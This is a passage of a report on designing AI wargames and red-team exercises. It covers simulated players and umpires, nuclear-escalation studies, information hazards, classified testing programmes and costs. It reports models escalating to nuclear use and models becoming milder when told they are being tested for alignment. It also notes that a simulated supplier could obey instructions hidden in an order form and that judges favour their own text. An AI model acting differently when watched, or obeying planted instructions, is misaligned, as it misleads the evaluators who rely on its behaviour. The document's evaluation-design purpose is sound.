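A simulated player consists of a language model, written instructions called a prompt, and a program that connects the model to the game. The prompt describes a role, such as a president or a fraudster, and usually a goal. Each turn, the program adds the current situation and a record of earlier events to the prompt. The model writes its move, an umpire decides the result, and the program updates the record.

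In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, each player had to assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program let old events fade from each player's memory but kept serious betrayals.

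A menu of moves makes games easy to compare, but it rules out the unexpected moves that free play allows. Letting players describe their own moves gives the umpire much more to decide.

### A simulated Russia and a simulated China

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute used ChatGPT to play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort. The prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation according to the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to produce a single national decision.

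When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded in several domains at once. It sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep pressing or hold back.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged how plausible the model's behaviour was. They recognised Russia's habit of applying ambiguous, deniable pressure, but the experts found the model too rational. It made no nuclear threats and never reacted out of proportion. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which rewarded caution and did not describe Vladimir Putin's personality. No human team played Russia for comparison, so the experts might have found the same fault with human players.

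The reviewers also noticed that everything the simulated Russia tried went smoothly, without the delays, corruption and poor communication that hamper real operations. This seriously limits its use for studying attack chains. The model could declare that ships, lawyers and film crews would act together, without simulating the briefings and late arrivals this would involve. A simulated player like this can suggest a combination of actions, but it can't show whether a real group could manage the handoffs needed to carry them out.

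CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game that the Washington think tank held on 21 July 2026. Members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan. Their opponent was an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided tokens among ten targets and won a target by placing three more tokens there than the other side.

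The agent first attacked West Coast ports, then expanded the attack to logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with their customers. On its third move, it shifted from disrupting systems to corrupting the data that logistics software uses to forecast demand and route cargo. Such an attack could be hard to notice, because bad data can pass through several organisations before anyone questions it.

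The rules explain much of this shift. Five of the ten targets already concerned AI or data, including logistics optimisation and sensor manipulation, so the agent did not have to come up with the idea of attacking them. It also saw how the Americans had defended themselves, and any competent attacker in a token game attacks where the defender has placed few tokens. CSIS concludes that the game showed how effectively an agent can mimic Beijing, but it reports no comparison with real Chinese decisions or with human experts playing China.

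### The dispute over nuclear escalation

Research on model players has focused on whether they start wars too readily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design of an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, one model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common and that violent or nuclear ones were rare.

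In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Newer models have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

Payne's study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. Payne appears to count every move above that threshold, including threats of strategic attack, so the figure may include games in which neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Players could choose from eight concessions, but none ever did, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of these cases the program had randomly escalated a lesser move to simulate an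 accident.

The article in War on the Rocks describes a game with a different result. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when that side was given the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. The article suggests that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions, though it notes that each version was run only a few times. Unlike in Payne's game, players at first had no set goals and could describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

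Even a few runs can rule out some rates of nuclear use. If one version were run three times without nuclear use, Payne's rate of 95% would almost certainly not apply to it, because at that rate only about one in 8,000 sets of three games would have no nuclear use. However, those three games would still be compatible with nuclear use in up to 63% of games, so they would not show that the players were reliably restrained.

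Payne's rules lend some support to the article's explanation, because they gave players a strong reason to escalate. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. But the model mattered too. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack within 16 turns. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

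Organisers could separate these explanations by running four sets of games, with or without an explicit objective and with either a menu of moves or free moves, and repeating all four with several models. In an AI assessment, they should give a simulated attacker the goal and deadline of the real attacker it represents, and publish the rules that reward each kind of move.

### Checking a player against something real

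Playing more games with the same model measures that model's behavior more precisely, but it does not show whether the model behaves like the person it represents. War on the Rocks compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale.

The most direct way to check whether a model plays realistically is to have people and models play the same role under the same rules. Opponents should not know which they face, and experts should judge transcripts with the players' identities removed. Organisers also need to compare the full range of moves, because a model that always makes the most common human choice would look realistic in every individual game but would never act like the occasional reckless player, who may matter most.

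They should then change the wording of the prompt. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in 32 situations. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and every model's average fell. The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models afterward.

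These models gave single ratings and did not play a game, but the result suggests that organisers could inadvertently make a simulated attacker milder by telling it that it is helping with a safety test. Elbaum and Panter also found that adding fewer than 50 words about de-escalation to a prompt of about 1,800 words reduced average escalation by 57%. They tested only one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

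A new version of a model can behave differently under the same prompt. Organisers should record the exact version they used and replay a fixed set of games whenever the version changes.

Organisers can also check a model against real cases, provided that its training data does not include the outcomes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project that replayed the World Wars with models as the countries. A model that matches history in such a game may only be reproducing its training data. Events after the model's training cutoff, or records of unpublished exercises, would make a fairer test. Because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen, organisers should ask the model for probabilities on many separate decisions, then score them in the same way as the experts' forecasts in a discussion game.

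### Models as umpires

A model umpire may give different rulings on the same action. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how often this happens, using 378 actions from nine games about a real incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. He kept every die roll the same and changed only how the umpire ruled.

Under fixed rules, the player's own estimate of success sets the number needed on a 20-sided die. In one example, a player estimated a 60% chance, which set the number at 9. The die showed 10 and the rules added 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could set the number itself, it required 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed. These changes lowered the chance of success before the roll from 70% to 45%.

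| Who sets the number | Outcomes changed when Opus 5 ruled again | Outcomes changed when Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled again |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed rules, which the model may adjust | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The model alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes about three percentage points more often than the models' own inconsistency would explain, but nine games are too few to be sure of this. Giving the umpire more or less freedom made a larger difference.

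Inconsistent rulings add up in an attack with several stages. If a second ruling changes each stage's outcome 15% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four stages changes is 48%. At 5% per stage, it is 19%. Organisers could miss this if they looked only at the total number of successes. A panel of four models changed 40 of the 378 outcomes set by the fixed rules, but most of the changes cancelled out and the number of successes rose by only eight.

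Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. His fixed rules are perfectly consistent, but they use the player's own odds, so an overconfident red team would succeed more often than it should. An AI assessment could instead use odds from earlier tests of each stage, and let the umpire adjust them within limits if it gives a written reason.

### Suppliers and victims who are not human

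Model players create a different problem when they play people whom the attacker has to deceive. A simulated supplier may be easier to fool than a person because, for example, it might obey an instruction hidden in an order form that a human clerk would ignore. It might also be harder to fool, because it reads every line and doesn't rush.

A simulated supplier that is too gullible or too suspicious can hide uplift. Suppose that real suppliers would accept 20% of false orders written without AI and 50% of those written with it, an uplift of 30 percentage points. A gullible simulated supplier might accept 85% and 95%, which reduces the measured uplift to 10 points. One that refused nearly every order would also hide the benefit. The measured uplift can therefore be wrong even in a fair comparison, where both groups of attackers face the same simulated supplier.

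Organisers can check for this before the exercise by showing the same set of genuine and false orders to the model and to people who do the job. They should compare how many false orders each accepts and how many genuine ones each refuses.

Developers train language models to be helpful, and that helpfulness can also distort a handoff. If the red team tries to book a laboratory machine on the wrong date, a simulated booking clerk might work out what the team needs and suggest the correct date. If a real clerk would have refused, graders should count the suggestion as a rescue.

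### When the tested model also plays or umpires

Using the tested model in other roles can hide its mistakes. Suppose it reads the date 03/04 in a stolen file as 3 April, when the company meant 4 March. If the same model plays the laboratory, it may read the date the same way and accept the booking. As umpire, it may then pass the whole stage, even though the plan would have failed at a real company.

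Suppose the tested model gets the date wrong in 20% of timetables, so its true success rate is 80%. If an unrelated umpire passed every correct timetable and missed one error in ten, the measured rate would be 82%. If the tested model acted as umpire, and also passed every correct timetable but missed eight errors in ten, the measured rate would be 96%.

Epstein cites a study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models acting as judges tend to prefer their own text, and that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. Using judges from different developers helps, and he cites another study in which a mixed panel of smaller models was less biased than one large judge. But models from different companies learn from many of the same texts, so they may still share a mistake. In Epstein's own test, disagreement within the panel did not indicate which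 rulings were fragile.

Organisers should therefore keep the tested model out of every other role. Ordinary software should check whatever it can, such as whether the machine is free on the date in the timetable. People should grade a sample of the remaining outcomes, including some on which all the models agree.

### Roles that models can already fill

Models are most useful for routine work where control staff can catch a mistake before it affects the result. They can draft injects, take notes and serve as response cells that answer players' questions from a fact sheet. War on the Rocks supports using AI to draft scenarios and injects and to collect data, though it is cautious about drawing conclusions from games between models.

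Models can also stand in for missing participants in training. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) added model-played teammates and a tutor to an online version of a card game about cyber incidents. Four graduate students each played it alone. They rated their willingness to use the online version at 4.25 out of 5 and the physical cards at 2.25, although they did not use the cards during the study. All four got full marks on a three-question quiz, which was too easy to show whether they had learned anything. The pilot showed that one person can practise without a facilitator or a group, which is enough for a training tool but would not be for a capability assessment.

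Even routine messages need checking. In the Arctic game, a supervisor looked for obvious errors, but the model still offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also justified a safety zone by citing a treaty that does not provide for one, an error the Latvian attaché noticed during play. Control staff should restrict a simulated response cell to facts they supply, and a person should approve any message that could change what the players do next.

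## Information hazards and secure venues

Control staff, specialists and simulated clerks all leave records of what they asked and answered. After a successful end-to-end run, someone who read all those records could learn how to carry out the attack, even if no single message would help them. Organisers therefore have to decide before an exercise who may see the whole attack chain. Every way of limiting access makes the results less realistic or harder to check.

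### How harmless pieces become secret

US courts have long accepted the mosaic effect. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared a piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which can help someone place other pieces even if it looks unimportant. In the four-stage example, a laboratory's booking schedule, a supplier's delivery times and the size at which a bank checks a payment are unremarkable on their own, but someone who has all three can work out how much money to raise and which day to book the machine.

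Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), the presidential order on US government secrets, allows classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. They must also reasonably expect disclosure of that relationship to damage national security, and it must fall into a category listed in the order, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. A working handoff between two domains could easily meet these conditions.

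The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A developer that runs an exercise with its own staff and money would normally fall outside the order and have to rely on contracts to keep the results secret. Government contractors and grant holders who produce something they think needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. When a result crosses four domains, it may not be obvious which agency is responsible, so organisers should settle that in advance.

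Specialists disagree about how far the power to classify compilations should reach. Quist argues in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that officials should not classify a collection of public facts if the compiler has added nothing, because an adversary could make the same collection. He mentions a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is public but the locations of all 500 are secret. It would be unclear under this rule whether a list of 499 was secret. If the full list is dangerous, officials should have protected some of the individual locations.

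Quist treats a collection of facts differently if an expert has selected or evaluated them, because the expert's contribution may need protection. A combined red team contributes in this way when it discards the combinations that fail and keeps one that works. Even on his stricter view, the team's results could therefore be classified, while a plain list of well-known attack methods in four domains could not.

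In a 2005 interview with WNYC Studios, David Pozen, then a Yale law student, objected that the mosaic argument could extend to "pretty much anything", because any fact might become dangerous when combined with some other fact. Someone requesting the information can hardly disprove that. In one case, the government used the argument to close a whole class of deportation hearings without looking at the issues in each one. Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which the argument had failed, when a court ordered the release of summary statistics on a type of search warrant. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts the theory as a fact about the world but observes that people usually offer it as an argument.

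A developer could cite information hazards to withhold an embarrassing result. To prevent this, it should have to name the connection it wants to keep secret and show it to a reviewer from outside the company. It might be enough to claim that one log shows how to get from the network to the laboratory, since the reviewer could check this, but not to claim only that the logs might help somebody.

### What a successful run gives away

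Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, includes information that might spread as well as information that already has. Four of his categories apply to joint exercises:

- **Data hazard:** specific details, such as the brief that the coordinator wrote for the laboratory specialist.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea that is dangerous even without details, such as the news that a route between two domains works.
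- **Attention hazard:** a signal that some publicly known facts matter more than others, which organisers send when they choose one scenario out of thousands.
- **Template hazard:** an example that others can copy, such as the way a successful team divided its work.

Bostrom points out that the more effectively defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. This applies to the list of handoffs that organisers draw up after a discussion game. If experts rank the handoffs by how much they expect AI to help, an attacker could use the ranking to decide what to try first.

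Some findings are more dangerous than others. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. If an attack requires several pieces, the hardest one to discover is the most hazardous, and each piece is less hazardous while the others remain unknown.

Suppose an attack needs three pieces of knowledge, and a group has a 10% chance of finding each one independently. Its chance of finding all three is 0.1%, and publishing one piece raises that to 1%. But if the other two pieces are already public, publishing the last one raises the chance from 10% to 100%. When every stage of an attack is common knowledge, the handoff between stages can be that last piece. Evidence that the stages fit together, which is the finding organisers most want, may then be the most hazardous thing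 the exercise produces.

Too much secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Few other groups could study the toxin or develop a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims about the antitoxins. A developer that hides a dangerous handoff could similarly leave competitors unable to block it, or prevent anyone from discovering that the original test was wrong.

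Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider information hazards before starting work, because a public argument about whether to release a result also draws attention to it. Exercise organisers should therefore write down in advance, for each handoff, whom they will tell if it succeeds.

### Invented names and harmless stand-ins

The simplest control is to invent the targets, attackers and dangerous materials. The Munich exercise that Severance and colleagues describe was set in the fictional country of Ankovia and involved an invented extremist group and virus. The published account names three kinds of biological design tool that the group used, but lists only legitimate applications for them, such as vaccine development. This worked well in a discussion because nobody had to make the plan succeed.

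Using an invented company as the target in a capability assessment could understate how much AI helps an attacker study a real one, because the model's training data may include a lot about real companies but nothing about the invented one. Organisers can write a website, news stories and staff profiles for the invented company, though these will probably be thinner than a real company's public record. They can estimate how much the missing training data affects the result by asking the model harmless questions about the invented company and several real ones.

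Harmless stand-ins, such as the dye-mixing task, protect against a different risk, which is legal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study AI assistance with real weapons development may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test similar but harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Developers also use stand-ins. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests of work that relates directly to harmful biological agents or to proxies for them.

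A stand-in task can preserve most of a handoff's difficulty, because an outdated timetable causes the same trouble whether the machine mixes dyes or something dangerous. But it can also make an attack look too easy, because it may not trigger the model's safeguards or require all the skills that the dangerous task does. Suppose a model produces a usable timetable in 58% of attempts at the dye task but would refuse half of the equivalent dangerous requests. An attacker who could not get around the refusals would succeed only about 29% of the time.

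### Keeping the specialists apart

If each specialist sees only one stage, a leak from one of them reveals only part of the plan. The separated red team described earlier already works this way, though its purpose is to isolate what AI contributes.

The separation is never complete, because every handoff shows the receiving specialist something about the previous stage. A laboratory specialist who gets a timetable with a company's logo on it may guess that someone stole it. Control staff could remove the logo, but editing the file would mean the attempt was no longer an end-to-end run.

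The main drawback of keeping specialists apart is that organisers cannot see how a real team combines its work. A finance specialist might mention a problem that a network specialist knows how to solve, and the two might find a route that neither would have found alone. If they never meet, organisers will miss such routes and may underestimate the danger.

One partial remedy is to measure the effect of separation in a harmless scenario. Suppose teams that talk freely succeed in 18 of 40 runs of the dye scenario and separated teams succeed in 9 of 40, so free conversation doubles the success rate. If separated teams then succeed in 6 of 40 runs (15%) of a more sensitive scenario, a rough estimate for teams that talk freely is 30%.

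That estimate has an approximate 95% interval of 11% to 81%, so it is far too uncertain to set a safety threshold. It also assumes that conversation helps equally in both scenarios. It is still useful as a warning that 15% may be too low, and getting it does not require anyone to discuss the sensitive plan in a group.

### Who holds the whole chain

Someone has to see the whole exercise to judge whether the attack worked. Limiting that access to a small control cell of perhaps three people reduces the number who could leak the plan, but also the number who could notice a mistake. If the same three people wrote the scenario, watched the runs and ruled on the outcomes, they may all overlook a step that could never work outside the exercise.

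Organisers can reduce this problem by bringing in a reviewer who had no part in the design and sees the complete record only after the last run. They also owe some protection to everyone who knows the whole chain, because that knowledge could make them targets, a risk Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard". Organisers should therefore name members of the control cell in published reports only with their consent.

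The exercise's records need as much care as the people involved. Plans, chat logs and scoring sheets can each reveal the attack chain, and testing an AI system creates further copies that organisers may forget, such as the developer's server logs and the agent's saved notes. Organisers should get a written commitment that nobody will train a model on these records, because a later version might learn the attack from them. They should also avoid asking a language model to summarise all the logs for the graders, because the summary would bring the separate details of the attack together in one document.

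A safer arrangement is to store each stage's logs separately, under different keys, and let only the control cell hold the index that connects them. Two people should have to approve any request to open logs from more than one stage. This slows graders, who need the logs from both sides of a handoff to trace an error to its source.

Deleting the index after grading reduces the risk further, but it stops later researchers from rechecking the result or asking new questions about it. Organisers should keep the index at least until an independent reviewer has finished, and set a date to reconsider whether to delete it.

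Participants will still remember what they learned after they leave a secure venue. A joint replay like the one used in tests on banks would teach everyone present the complete chain of steps. For a sensitive scenario, organisers can instead hold a separate meeting for each handoff between stages and invite only the specialists on either side. However, the organisers will then learn less about errors that start at the first stage and cause trouble at the last.

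### Reports for different readers

Obama's order tells officials to put secret material in a classified addendum, where practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document. AI exercise organisers could divide their reports in a similar way:

| Report | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Methods, imagined attacker's resources, complete runs attempted and completed in each arm, overall judgement |
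| Restricted | Government evaluators and safety staff at AI developers | Domains on either side of each risky handoff, uplift at that handoff, advice on safeguards |
| Closed | Control cell and named reviewers | Working plans, full logs and detailed scoring rubric |

The public report should give counts as well as a conclusion. RAND published the scores from its 2023 exercise, so readers could check its firm conclusion. They could not have done so if RAND had reported only that AI gave "no significant uplift". Publishing the number of complete runs that succeeded reveals almost nothing about how to carry out the attack.

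It is harder to decide which methods to publish. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) explains that detailed evaluation methods would help more countries test AI systems, but attackers could use leaked methods to draw out the dangerous capabilities being tested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a similar warning about techniques for eliciting such capabilities. Organisers can safely publish how they assigned people to arms and counted rescues, but the prompts that got a model to complete a dangerous handoff belong in the closed report.

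Outside evaluators also need information from the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards. Fuller disclosure helps evaluators interpret what they see but increases the security risk. For a joint exercise, details of the safeguards may matter most, because without those details evaluators cannot tell whether a model failed at a handoff or a filter stopped it.

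### Why nuclear questions need cleared staff

These controls are not enough for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of these weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. The category also covers the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and its use to produce energy. As Quist notes, the rule that information must be under government control does not apply to Restricted Data. The government has long held that such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company.

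An ordinary red team is impractical for testing what a chatbot can reveal about weapon design. The developer's staff usually cannot tell whether a detailed answer is correct. A specialist who can tell may have to rely on secret information, and merely confirming the answer could disclose a secret. The graders therefore need security clearances, and the model has to run on computers that the government has approved for classified work, because its answers may also be classified.

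Organisers cannot hand a nuclear stage to uncleared specialists on the grounds that each sees only a fragment. The Energy Department's classification guides contain what Quist calls the keystone principle: however finely classified nuclear information is divided, at least one part must stay classified.

Cleared staff are expensive to use as players, and weapons specialists, like other experts, probably find it hard to reason as if they didn't know what they know (the curse of knowledge). They are usually more useful as graders.

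### What governments have set up

The best-documented classified programme is a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

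After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written at a classification level that allowed NNSA to share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, and announced the result in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

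To test the classifier, Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA, which then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. This meant Anthropic did not have to share customer conversations with NNSA or learn NNSA's secrets. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

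Those percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, for instance, only about 81 were harmless, and a classifier could raise no false alarms on 81 prompts and still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. In real use, where nuclear conversations are rare, a rate that high would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. After deploying the classifier, Anthropic found false alarms in conversations about news from the Middle East. Reviewing several flagged conversations together showed that they were harmless.

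NNSA's list is a rare public example of a secure agency giving a company useful information without revealing the secrets behind it. But the programme covered only one domain, and neither partner has published the red team's findings.

The US government has a wider body that could organise joint exercises, the TRAINS taskforce, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2024 to test AI's national security risks. Its founding members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and included the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten national laboratories. Its remit included joint risk assessments and red-teaming in several domains, including nuclear security, biological security and cybersecurity. This remit is close to that of a combined red team, but the taskforce does not appear to have published results from a joint exercise.

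The US AI Safety Institute, which chaired TRAINS, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and it later helped to assess Kimi K3. By June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order that lets agencies vet advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an Associated Press story reprinted by NDTV.

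Other laboratory programmes mostly use AI for research. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes a plan to give about 15,000 scientists access to OpenAI's models, including one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI said its researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the models in nuclear security work. This arrangement puts advanced models and weapons experts in the same secure building, but it does not test what an attacker could do.

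In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud service, developed with Amazon Web Services, for secret Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that it is the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation for such data. NNSA plans to use it for a federal programme of AI-assisted science. Similar systems could also make it easier to test new models.

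The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and can work directly with security agencies. When it took its present name in February 2025, the government said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The UK does not appear to have published an account of classified nuclear testing as detailed as Anthropic's.

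### Results that outsiders cannot check

Secret tests can leave the public with contradictory accounts. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

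Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, which draws on a WIRED article, reports two further objections. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists supports cooperation between companies and the government, but warns that it places a lot of trust in the people who decide what a classifier should catch. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questions whether largely unregulated companies should have access to sensitive national security information. The shared list in the NNSA partnership partly addresses her objection but strengthens Stephenson's, because even the company must trust a list whose full basis it cannot see.

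Obama's order bars officials from classifying information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also lets people with authorised access challenge a classification before an impartial reviewer, and requires agencies to protect them from retaliation. Outside researchers have no such access, so they cannot use this process. Secret arrangements with no published rules are even harder to challenge. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that the administration was developing secret safety measures with companies while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

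Organisers can answer much of this criticism by publishing their methods, their counts and a summary judgement. They can also have a second cleared team, from another institution, grade a sample of the runs, and publish how often the two teams agreed. Before the first run, they could publish a digital fingerprint of the scoring rubric, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A cleared auditor could later use it to confirm that nobody had altered the rubric to suit the results. These steps make false or careless claims harder to sustain, although the public still cannot see the evidence.

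Slow access is a more practical objection. NNSA's first pilot included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been public for about five months when Axios reported on the testing. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, has said the government can no longer work with procurement cycles of five to seven years. Even the month allowed under the 2026 order is shorter than the seven weeks RAND gave its red teams for planning alone. Organisers would need to have the scenario, staff and computers ready before they received the model, then use the month to repeat the few handoffs that mattered most in earlier exercises.

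Nationality can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company complied by disabling the models for all customers. Under a similar order, a British money-laundering specialist could not join an American red team, though organisers could still ask them to write the finance scenario and grade the outputs.

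The national laboratories also lack some of the necessary expertise. They are strong in nuclear science, biology and cybersecurity, but money laundering and public persuasion are not their main fields, and TRAINS had no financial regulator among its founding members. Moving the whole exercise to a laboratory would therefore protect the secrets but weaken the exercise's coverage of those two domains.

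A better arrangement puts only the sensitive stage in the classified venue. The finance, network and influence teams would work outside it, and a reviewer would check all information before it left the venue. In the four-stage example, the reviewer might release only a completion date and a statement that the laboratory task had worked.

That check changes the handoff. The reviewer may delete a confusing paragraph or reduce three pages of uncertain results to one clear sentence, and either edit would do some of the next team's integration work. Organisers should limit the reviewer to deletions from a standard form and log each one. If the reviewer has to rewrite anything, organisers should treat the run as rescued from that point.

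## Cost, staffing and repeatability

Secure rooms, separate teams and independent graders raise the cost of an exercise. Few organisers publish full accounts, and the available figures usually leave out participants' time.

### What past exercises consumed

The usual cost figure for TOPOFF 2 is $16 million, an Associated Press estimate reported in CIDRAP News' *Multistate exercise tests response to biological, radiological attacks* (2003). Seattle Weekly's *What a Disaster* notes that this excludes participants' hours and the costs to local governments. Planning took more than a year in Washington State, according to the University of Washington School of Public Health (2003).

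Relias Media's *TOPOFF exercise includes chemicals, airborne plague* (2005) puts the cost of TOPOFF 3 at about $16 million, while the DHS Office of Inspector General's itemised account totals $21,487,631. The official figure is more reliable but still too low, because it covers only the office that sponsored the exercise. Adding estimates from Connecticut, New Jersey, FEMA and the Department of Veterans Affairs brings the total to about $26 million. This still excludes most other federal agencies, because nobody collected their costs.

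The Millennium Challenge exercise cost $250 million, according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), and involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, according to the final report from U.S. Joint Forces Command. At the low end of the cost range, Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites a paper by AISI for the price of a single AI run on "The Last Ones".

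| Exercise | People | What it consumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2 (2003) | Over 8,500 | About $16 million, without local costs | CIDRAP News |
| TOPOFF 3 (2005) | Over 10,000 | $21.5 million for one office, about 20 months of planning | DHS Office of Inspector General |
| Millennium Challenge 2002 | Over 13,500 | $250 million, two years of development | Zenko |
| Cyber Shield 2026 | Over 1,000 | 300 support staff, over a year of planning | Ramírez-Rodríguez |
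| 52 RAND discussion games (to October 2025) | About 13 per game | Over 1,400 player-hours | Girven |
| Novice laboratory trial (2025) | 153 | About 22,600 participant-hours | Hong and colleagues |
| One run of Claude Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" | None | About $80 of computing, 10 hours | Bowley |
| One run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | None | $168 and 15.4 hours (medians) | Help Net Security |

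People account for most of the cost. In the official account of TOPOFF 3, labour, subcontractors and consultants make up 77% of the spending.

Expensive resources can also distort an exercise. The live troops in Millennium Challenge were available for only 36 hours, which put pressure on the controllers to restore the sunken fleet before that time ran out. Organisers of an AI assessment would face similar pressure if they booked a laboratory for Friday and the red team failed on Wednesday. They should book such resources only once a team has reached the stage that needs them.

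### How many teams a comparison needs

Suppose organisers expect combined red teams to complete the four-stage plan 10% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with it. They want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI makes no difference. The number of teams in each arm is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

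Here *a* and *b* are the two success rates and *m* is their average. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, each arm needs 62 teams. If four specialists work on each team for two days, the two arms need 496 specialist places and 992 specialist-days. At an assumed fee of $1,000 a day, the specialists cost about $1 million, not including pay for coordinators, control staff and graders.

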